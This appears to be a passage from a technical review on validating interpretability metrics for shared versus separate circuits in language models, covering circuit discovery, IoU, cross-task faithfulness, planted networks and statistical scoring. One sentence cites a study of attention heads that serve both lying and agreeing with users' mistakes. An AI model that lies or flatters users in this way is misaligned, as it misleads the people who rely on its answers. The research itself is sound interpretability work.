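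Redundancy remains a problem because the method favours explanations with few components, so it may drop one of two copies when either suffices. On the network with planted backup copying, it missed many of the attention components. As a partial check, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose deleting a component from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model that contains only the components found. If the deletion does clear damage in the reduced model and almost none in the full one, something outside the decomposition is probably compensating for the loss. The check gave preliminary signs of such hidden copies in a decomposition for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, but none for the two lines of Python.

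## Testing circuit overlap and transfer between tasks

Researchers more often find a circuit for each task separately than decompose a model for two tasks at once. They then count what the two circuits share, or test whether one task's circuit can perform the other task.

### From two circuits to a score

Circuit discovery treats a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge from one node to another means that the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

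1. Pair each input with a counterfactual input of the same length that has a different answer.
2. For each edge, measure or estimate how much the output changes when the edge carries its activation from the counterfactual input.
3. Average these scores over all the examples of the task.
4. Keep the highest-ranked edges, for instance the top 5%.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects in step 2 from gradients, and its refinement EAP-IG averages the gradients along a path between the two inputs. ACDC instead works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge pruning learns a mask over all the edges at once, much like the weight masks for double addition.

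If the circuits for roles P and Q have the edge sets E_P and E_Q, their edge IoU is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|E_P \cap E_Q|}{|E_P \cup E_Q|}$$

Node IoU is the same ratio for nodes. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well P's circuit C_P performs role Q when every edge outside it carries counterfactual activity:

$$f(C_P, Q) = \frac{m_Q(C_P) - m_Q(\varnothing)}{m_Q(G) - m_Q(\varnothing)}$$

Here m_Q is the average lead of the right answer over the counterfactual one on Q's inputs, G is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with counterfactual activity on every edge. If the lead is 5 in the full model, 1 in the empty circuit and 2 in P's circuit, the faithfulness is 1/4. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the full model's lead is only slightly larger than the empty circuit's. Rai and colleagues excluded a comparison between two versions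 of the same task for this reason, after one circuit scored 2.49.

The compiled letter program shows what the scores should be for planted sharing. If each counterfactual changes the letter but not the role, the circuit for either role runs from the input through a letter head, then through the first and second MLP blocks to the output.

| | One shared variable | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in each role's circuit | 4 | 4 |
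| Edges in common | 4 | 2 |
| Node IoU (heads and MLP blocks) | 3/3 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Edge IoU | 4/4 = 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Faithfulness of P's circuit on Q | 1 | 0 |

The two-copy program has separate letter heads, but its correct edge IoU is 0.33 because both roles use the same MLP blocks. Faithfulness is 0 because Q needs its own letter head, which now supplies the counterfactual letter. IoU counts every edge equally, even though one missing edge can stop a role from working.

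Chance alone also produces some overlap. If the circuits contain fractions p and q of all the edges, chosen at random, the expected IoU is approximately

$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

If two circuits are chosen at random and each contains 5% of the edges, their expected intersection over union (IoU) is about 0.026. If each contains 70% of the nodes, it is about 0.54. A node IoU of 0.5 can therefore arise by chance, so a report of overlap should always give the sizes of the circuits.

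### How discovery errors change the overlap

An overlap score inherits every mistake in the two circuits it compares. Suppose each true circuit has n edges and s of them are shared. A discovery method finds each true edge with probability r, independently for the two circuits, and adds a spurious edges to each. If the spurious edges never coincide, the IoU comes out at about

$$\frac{r^2 s}{2(rn + a) - r^2 s}$$

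The table applies this to circuits of 100 edges, with r = 0.8 and a = 20. The last column shows the case where the method adds the same 20 spurious edges to both circuits.

| Truly shared edges | True IoU | Edges missed, none added | Different spurious edges | Same spurious edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

Independent errors make shared mechanisms look more separate, while errors repeated across tasks make separate mechanisms look more shared. Repeated errors are quite likely when the method has to select a fixed number of edges. If the true circuits have fewer edges than that, the method has to fill the remaining places and may well pick the same generally influential edges for every task. In the middle row, the errors happen to cancel and the score is nearly right.

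A discovery method can score well and still make many errors. Researchers often score a method by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a graph has 32,491 edges, the number in GPT-2 small, and 325 of them belong to the true circuit. A method that finds 90% of the true edges and wrongly keeps 5% of the others would have an area of about 0.93 or more, but it would return about 290 true edges and 1,600 false ones. If the errors were independent, two identical circuits would get an IoU of 0.10 and two disjoint ones 0.03, a difference of only 0.07.

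In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues reported that edge pruning recovered the exact circuits of two networks compiled with Tracr. InterpBench's trained networks are a more demanding test, but a low score on them could result from their small gradients or imperfect ground-truth circuits rather than from the method being tested.

Success on language models is a different kind of evidence from success on networks with planted circuits. When Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to search GPT-2 small for the circuit that compares two numbers, it selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This agreement is encouraging, but nobody planted the circuit, so edges that both searches missed would not be counted as errors.

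An experimenter can at least measure how much circuits found for the same task overlap. Rai and colleagues split the examples of one task variant in half, found a circuit for each half, and got an IoU of only 0.58 between the two. An IoU of 0.45 between circuits for different tasks would therefore be about three quarters of the way from chance to the same-task score, so a researcher who compared it with 1 would underestimate the sharing.

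### From overlap to faithfulness

Early comparisons relied mostly on overlap. In their main analysis, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for naming the right person and naming an object's colour shared about 78% of their attention heads. They also tested the similarity causally by adjusting four heads so that the colour circuit behaved more like the other one, which raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. The intervention is better evidence than the overlap percentage because it shows that one task's mechanism can be used for the other.

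In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argued that researchers should use faithfulness rather than overlap to compare the mechanisms behind different tasks. They found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both had high node overlap with circuits that earlier researchers had found by causal interventions, but the EAP circuits were less faithful.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank used both measures in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a transformer on ten string-editing operations and found a circuit for each. The circuits for similar operations had notable node overlap and cross-task faithfulness, and combined circuits could perform more complex operations. The researchers knew how similar the operations were, but not whether the network shared mechanisms between them, because a network can learn the same operation twice, as double addition shows.

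### One circuit for a mixture of two tasks

Faithfulness also has a weakness, which Rai and colleagues showed by deliberately mixing tasks. They used four tasks: adding numbers, naming the right person, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads what each box contains and must name the contents of one. For each pair of tasks, they found one circuit from each task alone and one from a half-and-half mixture. They used 600 examples for every circuit they found with a gradient-based method. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, and they tested it on held-out examples of each task separately.

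| Method, model, tasks A and B | A's circuit on A, B | B's circuit on A, B | Mixed circuit on A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, Llama-3.1-8B, addition and entity binding | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| EAP-IG, Llama-3.1-8B, addition and sequences | 0.92, 0.34 | 0.55, 0.74 | 0.90, 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, GPT-2 small, names and sequences | 0.63, 0.24 | −0.47, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| EAP, Llama-3.1-8B, addition and entity binding | 0.92, −0.13 | 0.02, 0.49 | 0.71, 0.08 |

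In the first row, each single-task circuit is nearly useless for the other task, but the mixed circuit performs both. The mixed circuit's edges suggest that it does not use one mechanism for both tasks, although a researcher who saw only that circuit might conclude that it does. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

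This happens because step 3 averages each edge's scores over the mixture. An edge that scores 10 on one task and 0 on the other averages 5, so it ranks above an edge that scores 1 on both. If the budget is large enough, the top of the ranking contains the important edges of each task.

The pattern held for all ten pairs that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, in that no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. It also held for the one pair they tested by patching every edge directly, and for seven of the nine pairs they tested with EAP. In one of the two exceptions, shown in the table's last row, the mixed circuit kept addition but lost entity binding. Mixing circuits can therefore make the result of a faithfulness test misleading, but does not always do so.

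The same data also show that overlap is weak evidence of transfer. The addition and entity-binding circuits are the same size, and the 28% figure means they share at least that fraction of their edges, so their IoU is at least 0.28/1.72, or 0.16. This is six times the chance level, yet neither circuit transfers to the other task.

Rai and colleagues mixed the tasks in the data themselves, so they knew which task each example came from, but not whether the model handles the tasks separately. They inferred that from poor cross-task faithfulness, which is the same kind of measure as the one being tested. A single-task circuit could also fail to transfer because the search missed a few edges that the other task needs. EAP circuits were sometimes no better than an empty circuit even on the task they came from. Repeating the experiment on two compiled programs joined under a role token would remove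 this doubt.

In practice, a contaminated dataset can mislead separation metrics by making separate mechanisms look shared. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found using only sequence examples was worse than useless for naming people, but when 30% of the examples came from the naming task, the circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated naming circuit. Similarly, if the model handles a fair number of role P's examples as role Q, P's circuit may perform Q well even if the two roles use separate mechanisms. Personas seem especially vulnerable because nobody can be sure that a model stays in character on every prompt.

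Even one well-defined task may be a mixture. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of their four tasks by changing, for example, the word order or the number of names, and tested 136 pairs of variants. They counted a transfer as failed only if the borrowed circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than resampling noise could explain. Transfer worked in both directions for 43 pairs (median IoU 0.54), in one direction for 86 (0.55), and in neither for 7 (0.45), so IoU could not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because Q's mechanism may be part of P's or the two may overlap only partially.

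### Recovering the planted mixture

Rai and colleagues knew the composition of their mixtures, so they could test whether their method would find it. The method scores every edge separately for each example and keeps the edges that account for 99% of the total. It then compresses each example's result to 20 numbers and groups similar examples by k-means clustering. It uses no task labels and sets the number of groups with a standard statistical rule.

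In all three models, every group contained examples of only one task. But the method found seven groups for two tasks in GPT-2 small, seven for three tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, and eleven for four tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the extra groups matched variants of a task, such as prompts with three names instead of two, while others did not. The method therefore separates tasks well but overestimates how many there are. Treating each group as a mechanism would also overestimate the number of mechanisms, unless the model processes the variants differently.

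The tasks also differ greatly in vocabulary and format, so pure groups could reflect these differences in the input. This explanation is less likely because, in Qwen2.5-7B, the method did not separate entity-binding prompts with commas from those with full stops, even though it had to form two groups. As another control, circuits from random groups of the same sizes were faithful to both tasks, as expected of groups that mix the two.

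The evidence is weaker within tasks. The rule for choosing the number of groups produced too many, so Rai and colleagues supplied the correct number. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer in either direction, the groups largely matched the variants. The circuits found from these groups clearly separated the two variants in four of the seven cases, while circuits from random groups separated them in two. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

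### Many circuits for one task

Low overlap can also suggest two mechanisms where there may be only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for different circuits that perform the same task. They learned a mask over the edges, then learned a second mask with an added penalty on every edge the first had kept. For the name-completion task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. When the researchers set all other edges to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every test example.

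The circuits shared 96 edges, an edge IoU of 4.1%, and their node IoU was 64.2%. The formula for random circuits of these sizes gives about 1.9% for edges and 54% for nodes, so both scores are only modestly above chance. Taken alone, the node score looks like substantial sharing and the edge score like almost none. On eight other sets of prompts, the edge IoU was between 5% and 11%.

The penalty accounts for much of the separation. When Chen and colleagues changed only the random seed, the two name-completion circuits had an edge IoU of 18.5%. That is far above chance, but most researchers would still report different mechanisms from it. ACDC's circuits also changed with the order in which it visited the heads within a layer, and EAP's changed with the names in the prompts.

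Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits and no privileged one, but their results could also mean that circuits with a negligible IoU share a small mechanism that accounts for most of their accuracy. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had just 11 edges in common, 0.15% of the edges that appeared in any of them, yet those 11 edges alone performed the task with over 90% accuracy. Three of them achieved 86.7%, and removing any two of these three from the full model reduced its accuracy to about 31%. Chen and colleagues reply that this shared core is not necessary, because circuits without it can handle each of the task's two word orders separately. That may be true, but then the overall task looks like another mixture.

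The first pair of circuits raises a similar doubt. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though all but 96 of the larger circuit's edges remained. Either those 96 edges matter a great deal or the rest of the network interferes with the larger circuit. In both cases, the larger circuit is not an independent backup. The search also trained each mask to make the rest of the network fail, so it favoured edges whose removal does the most damage.

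Another reason for caution is that the masks only had to make the right name more likely than the wrong one. Using edge pruning, Chen and colleagues compared a task-only loss with a stricter one that required the circuit to match the model's whole output distribution. The lowest IoU between any two name-completion circuits was 0.064 with the task-only loss and 0.34 with the stricter one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the stricter loss only makes the circuits look stable, because it keeps edges that preserve the general output. But circuits found with the task-only loss may get the right answer in a way the full model does not. Deciding between these explanations would require a network whose circuit is known.

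In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same, copying a token from earlier in the sequence, and varied how common the tokens were. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands or from a control sample. The researchers used ACDC to find three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in all. The circuits differed between bands and were larger for rare tokens, which looks like specialisation.

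Transfer tests did not support this apparent specialisation, because edges that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In the four models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions confirmed that the model could use activations from one band in place of those from another. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band also differed, so part of the apparent specialisation was noise from the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. Their result concerns components and edges, so the bands could still rely on different features within a component.

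The transfer tests worked only because the researchers kept exactly the edges that ACDC had selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of each selected component. This can make two circuits identical even if they connect the same components differently, and here it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. High cross-task faithfulness measured this way may come from edges that belong to neither circuit.

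A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect separate mechanisms where they exist, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, each signalled by a cue. Under one rule, the network must copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and under the other it must answer from a memorised table instead of the prompt. Before searching for circuits, they confirmed by direct ablation that six of the networks used different groups of components for the two rules. Both the overlap and transfer tests detected the separation in these six.

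This control is the closest these studies come to a test with a known answer. But the networks were free to learn any weights, and the reference answer came from ablation, which may miss the same things that circuit discovery misses. The two rules are also very different, which makes their separation easy to detect. A harder control would build two copies of the same operation into a network, one for each rule, and compare it with a network in which both rules use a single copy.

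## Scoring a metric against the planted answers

Two networks form a *matched pair* if they behave identically but one has a separate copy of an operation for each role and the other has a single shared copy. A metric that gives both networks the same score cannot detect the planted difference. A proper validation needs many such pairs, as well as scoring rules that the experimenter fixes before seeing the results.

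### Designing the test

The shared and separate networks must match in size as well as behaviour. The compiled letter program has two attention heads when the roles share the letter variable and three when they don't, so a metric could be right every time just by counting heads. Adding a spare head and five spare dimensions to the shared network prevents this. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares only circuits of equal size, because a smaller circuit might preserve less behaviour just because it has fewer components.

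Roles in ordinary models may share some steps and not others, so the benchmark also needs intermediate cases. If each role has four steps, the programmer can write zero to four of them as shared variables and duplicate the rest. This gives five planted degrees of sharing, from 0% to 100%, at the level of the program's variables.

Each design needs several networks with different random seeds, since a result from a single network may be a fluke. Klabunde and colleagues trained five models per group for three of ReSi's six tests. Compiled weights have no seed, but the experimenter can vary the program and the order of the heads instead.

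The metric may give different scores when run repeatedly on the same network. Chanin ran targeted probe perturbation five times on one unchanged autoencoder. With 50 latents removed, the score averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. He calculated that two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

A random baseline gives the score of a metric that detects nothing. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for attention heads that serve both lying and agreeing with a user's mistakes, keeps the top √N of a model's N heads for each task. Two random sets of that size share one head on average. The paper also uses a baseline that accounts for layers, which is stricter if important heads cluster in the same layers for every task. Some benchmarks are too easy. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural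 Networks* (2022) notes that for some datasets, choosing random nodes or edges is enough to recover the official explanation.

Finally, the experimenter splits the networks into a development set and a held-out set, and uses the development set to choose every setting, including the layer and the threshold above which a score counts as "separate". The held-out set should contain different programs, not just different prompts. Geng and colleagues used 100 prompts for validation and another 100 for testing. This guards against results that depend on particular prompts, but it wouldn't reveal that a threshold works on only one network.

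### Sensitivity and specificity

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) provides a good model for such a test. It treats a similarity measure as a classifier that labels two representations as essentially the same or importantly different. The measure should respond to changes that matter (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

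They began with two intuitive tests on the language model BERT. One, the specificity test, compared networks that differed only in their random seed, so their corresponding layers should be similar. The measure PWCCA finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which activity correlates most strongly, and takes a weighted average of the correlations. It failed the test because it rated layer 7 of one network as further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better on this test.

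The sensitivity test deleted the principal components of a layer's activity, starting with the smallest. Ding and colleagues counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the average distance between networks with different seeds. In the last layer, CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were deleted, when a probe's accuracy had already fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

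To replace these intuitions with a number, they used the following procedure:

1. Collect representations that vary in some respect, such as seed or layer.
2. Choose a reference representation A, usually the one with the highest accuracy f(A) on some test.
3. For every other representation B, compute the difference in accuracy |f(A) − f(B)| and the measure's distance d(A, B).
4. Report the rank correlation between the two.

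The Spearman rank correlations for language models included these:

| What varied | Accuracy used as f | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
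| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent, although no measure did well in the last two rows. The results in the third row cast doubt on the original specificity test. The 100 models in that row differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but their accuracy on misleading sentences ranged from 0% to nearly 60%, and all three measures partly tracked this variation. Some of the measures' sensitivity to seed, which had looked like an error, therefore reflected real differences between the models.

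Ding and colleagues also avoided significance tests for the first two rows, because representations from the same network are not independent. Ten twelve-layer networks provide 120 representations but only ten independent samples.

To score separation metrics with their procedure, the experimenter has to replace f with the planted degree of sharing, because the networks in a matched pair behave identically and every difference in accuracy would be zero. The experimenter then checks that the metric's value changes when sharing changes but not when only the seed does.

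### Which statistic to report

If a metric gives a yes-or-no result at a fixed threshold, report its sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the proportion of separate role pairs that the metric classifies as separate, and specificity is the proportion of shared role pairs that it classifies as shared. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity.

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is suited to comparing metrics that have no agreed threshold. For role pairs, it is the probability that a random separate pair gets a higher separation score than a random shared one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every shared pair scores 0.1 and every separate pair scores 0.2, the AUROC is 1, even though a threshold of 0.5 would label them all "shared".

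In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether similarity measures could tell apart families of image models, and their results show how much the choice of statistic can matter. Procrustes alignment and soft matching, which pairs up individual units, had almost the same AUROC (0.898 and 0.899), but their d′ values (the gap between average scores divided by their spread) were 3.03 and 3.59. RSA ranked first on both statistics, but this version is unaffected by rotation, so like CKA it cannot show whether two roles share a unit.

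The chance score is not always 0.5 either. For most of ReSi's grouped tests, Klabunde and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, because the numbers of pairs within and between groups differ. For a random measure, this area is roughly the proportion of pairs within a group. With five groups of five models, that is 50 of 300 pairs, or 0.17.

Rank correlation is the right choice when the benchmark has several planted degrees of sharing and the metric should put them in order. It doesn't show whether the metric's scores differ enough to be useful. A metric that returned 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 for the five degrees would have a perfect rank correlation, although ordinary noise could easily change the order.

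### Rare separation and false alarms

In an invented example, a benchmark contains 20 role pairs planted as separate and 20 planted as shared, each in its own network. A metric classifies 18 of the separate pairs and 6 of the shared ones as separate. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 30%. Its precision, the proportion of pairs classified as separate that really are separate, is 18/24, or 75%.

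If only one role pair in five is truly separate in the model of interest, 100 pairs would include 20 separate ones and 80 shared ones. The metric would correctly call 18 of the separate pairs separate, but it would also call 24 of the shared pairs separate. Precision would fall to 18/42, or 43%, so most "separate" verdicts would be wrong. Of the 58 "shared" verdicts, 56 would be right. The drop in precision would occur only because separate pairs are far rarer in this model than in the benchmark.

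The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 20 shared pairs. For an observed rate p̂ among n pairs, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With p̂ = 0.3 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Even if the sensitivity were exactly 90%, precision in the model of interest could range from about 30% to 61%. With 100 shared pairs and 30 false alarms, the interval would narrow to 22% to 40%.

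### Planting that favours the metric

A validation is circular if the method used to plant the answers gives some metrics an advantage. For example, metrics that use interchange interventions may score better on networks trained with those same interventions, as in SIIT.

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on InterpBench. ACDC, which replaces activations, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which uses gradients to learn a mask over components. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, showed no clear difference between the two. SIIT may have helped ACDC because it trains networks to respond cleanly to replaced activations, and it may have hampered subnetwork probing because it leaves the networks with very small gradients. But the small gradients can't have hampered every gradient-based method, because EAP-IG also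 uses gradients and its results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

Geng and colleagues provide further evidence that the type of intervention matters. They altered known circuits without changing their size, compared the altered circuits in pairs, and counted how often a faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well. Across ten InterpBench models, this happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs when they replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, and in 8.4% to 70.2% when they replaced it with zeros.

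SIIT may explain part of this gap, but a similar gap appeared in ordinary language models trained without interchange interventions. Another likely reason is that Geng and colleagues used activity from other prompts to measure how well each circuit reproduced the model's answers. This measure favours the intervention that also uses activity from other prompts.

The remedy is to plant the same sharing in a second way, for example by compiling it or by fixing the wiring. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) sets the weights of an image classifier by hand because a trained one may pick up quirks that its answer key omits. Compiled networks are also biased, because their tidy variables favour metrics that count units. But a metric that scores well on both kinds of network is unlikely to do so because of either bias alone.

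Inputs can cause circularity too. If separate roles always have separate vocabularies, as addition and division did in the loss-kernel experiment, a metric that detects only the words will look perfect. The same ambiguity arises in ordinary models. Li and Subramani found that circuit overlap was highest between related tasks, some of which also shared a multiple-choice format. With one of their methods, the IoU between a colour-copying task and two sets of science questions was between 0.46 and 0.86. When Rai and colleagues varied the prompts within a single task, average IoU ranged from 0.30 to 0.66.

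The experimenter can remove this confound by building four groups of equal size: a shared mechanism with one vocabulary, a shared mechanism with two, separate mechanisms with one, and separate mechanisms with two. A metric that responds only to vocabulary would then have an AUROC of 0.5 instead of 1.

### When the metric and the answer key disagree

If a metric reports separate mechanisms in a network that was supposed to learn a shared one, either the metric is wrong or the network did not learn the shared mechanism. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that generated the correct labels from those the model actually uses. A separation metric should be judged only against the mechanisms the network actually uses. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) likewise objects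 to blaming an explanation method when nobody has shown that the model learned the assumed answer.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) shows how planting through data can go wrong. The official explanation for a node's label was a house-shaped pattern of connections, but a square or a triangle alone predicted the label nearly as well. A network could therefore ignore part of the house and still do the task, and a method that correctly reported this would score lower.

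When a metric disagrees with the planted answer, the network needs an independent check. If the check confirms the planted answer, the metric is wrong. Otherwise, the network should not count for or against the metric.

Before running the metric, the experimenter must check that the planting worked in every network. If they check only the networks where the metric disagrees with the answer key, they will excuse some of the metric's apparent errors but miss failed plantings where the metric happened to agree with the wrong answer.

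When the metric is at fault, supplying part of the planted answer can help locate the problem. For directional ablation, the experimenter can provide the planted directions. If the verdict is then right, the search for directions failed; if it is still wrong, the fault lies in the ablation or the score. Geng and colleagues similarly removed the search from their test by constructing the circuits themselves, and showed that the faithfulness score could still lead to the wrong choice.

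### A checklist for published validations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that interpretability research lacks widely accepted standards for evaluation, so readers have to judge each validation for themselves. These questions cover the main risks:

1. Did the researchers plant the answer, or did they take it from expert analyses? Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, warn that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete.
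2. Do the metric and the answer key refer to the same level, such as neurons or directions?
3. Do the shared and separate networks match in behaviour, size and inputs?
4. Did an independent check confirm the planting in every network, and how many networks failed it?
5. Did the researchers fix the threshold and other settings before testing on held-out networks?
6. Does the result hold for more than one way of planting?
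7. Do they report the false-alarm rate with an interval, the number of independent networks and a random baseline?

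## Applying a validated metric to an ordinary trained model

We don't know in advance which mechanisms are shared in an ordinary language model, so confidence in a finding of "shared" or "separate" has to come from how well the metric performed on planted networks. Three 2026 studies reported such findings about language models without testing their metrics on planted sharing, but we can identify planted networks that would test each claim.

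### Language and arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some tasks differ only in notation, such as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". Others use the same expressions but instruct the model either to calculate the result or to spell the expression out. For each task, they ran EAP-IG on 500 pairs of inputs and kept the top 2.5% of edges. They then compared the tasks using edge IoU and cross-task faithfulness.

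Edge IoU was generally low. Faithfulness varied more, as these scores for Qwen3-8B show:

| Circuit found on | Arithmetic in digits | Arithmetic in words | Spelling out | Subject–verb agreement | Pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
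| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

Each arithmetic circuit works about as well on the other notation as on its own, but neither works on the two grammar tasks. The grammar circuits partly work on arithmetic, where they score about 40% as high as the arithmetic circuits. Three of the other four models show a similar asymmetry. Kisako and colleagues report no scores for random circuits of the same size, so the 40% score could reflect real sharing or simply be what any 2.5% of the edges would achieve.

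Kisako and colleagues suspect that the spelling circuit scored 0.48 on arithmetic because the fixed circuit size required including edges that spelling doesn't need. When they instead used the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85 on that task, transfer from spelling fell and the broad separation between language and arithmetic remained.

Two parsing tasks test the claim most directly. The model must name the first term to calculate in an expression, or the head word of the lowest constituent in a short sentence. Each task's circuit did poorly on the other task. On sentences, the expression circuit scored 0.14, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit. On expressions, the sentence circuit scored 0.18, compared with 0.57 for the expression circuit. Kisako and colleagues tentatively conclude that there is no clear evidence of a shared circuit.

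However, a small hypothetical design shows that both of their measures can miss a shared parser. Suppose each role has its own reader, which translates its vocabulary into a common code, and its own writer, which produces the answer. A parser connects the reader to the writer. In one network the roles share the same parser, and in the other each role has its own copy.

| | One shared parser | Two parsers |
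|---|---|---|
| Edge IoU | 0 | 0 |
| Node IoU | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0 |
| Cross-task faithfulness | 0 | 0 |

Each role's circuit has four edges, and each edge touches that role's own reader or writer. The two circuits therefore share no edges, so their edge IoU is 0 even when they share a parser. Each circuit's faithfulness on the other role is also 0, because it lacks that role's reader and writer. If the parser were two components long, the edge IoU would rise only to 1/9 and faithfulness would stay at 0.

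An interchange intervention between the roles could distinguish these networks. The experimenter would run the network on an arithmetic expression and replace the parser's activity with its activity on a sentence of the opposite structure. If the parser is shared, the answer should change to the one the opposite structure would give. This should not happen with two parsers, because the arithmetic parser has no useful activity on sentences.

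### Neurons for four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues make a broader claim in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used gradients at the last prompt token to estimate how much each MLP neuron matters to the answer, and kept the top 0.1%.

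The average IoU was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Then, as the model did one task, the researchers replaced the activity of another task's top neurons with activity from an input with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The evidence was weakest for social reasoning, where ablation within the domain lowered accuracy by only 7.9 points and the difference from other domains was not statistically significant.

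The overall pattern held in each model and at four cutoffs, and zero and mean ablation gave similar results in the one model tested. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap matched the four domains much better than grouping them by prompt similarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the best prompt measure 0.39.

An IoU of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons, so even tasks within a domain have mostly different ones. Han and colleagues don't report the overlap between the top neurons found from two halves of the same task's data, which would show how close 23% is to the maximum. At the other extreme, an IoU of 3.0% is low but far above the roughly 0.05% expected for two random sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons.

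The separation also shrinks when the cutoff includes more neurons. With the top 5% of neurons, the IoU was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% of neurons for one task lowered performance by about 17 points on a task in another domain, compared with 43 on a task in the same domain. The evidence therefore supports specialisation among the most influential neurons and considerable sharing among the less influential ones.

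To check whether the data alone could produce the pattern, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which fails most of the reasoning tasks. The analysis recovered only the division between language and everything else. This result is useful, but it doesn't test sharing, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem and so had little relevant computation, shared or separate, for the method to find. A better control would be a planted network that solves all the tasks with one mechanism. If the metric still found domains there, the finding in large models would be in doubt.

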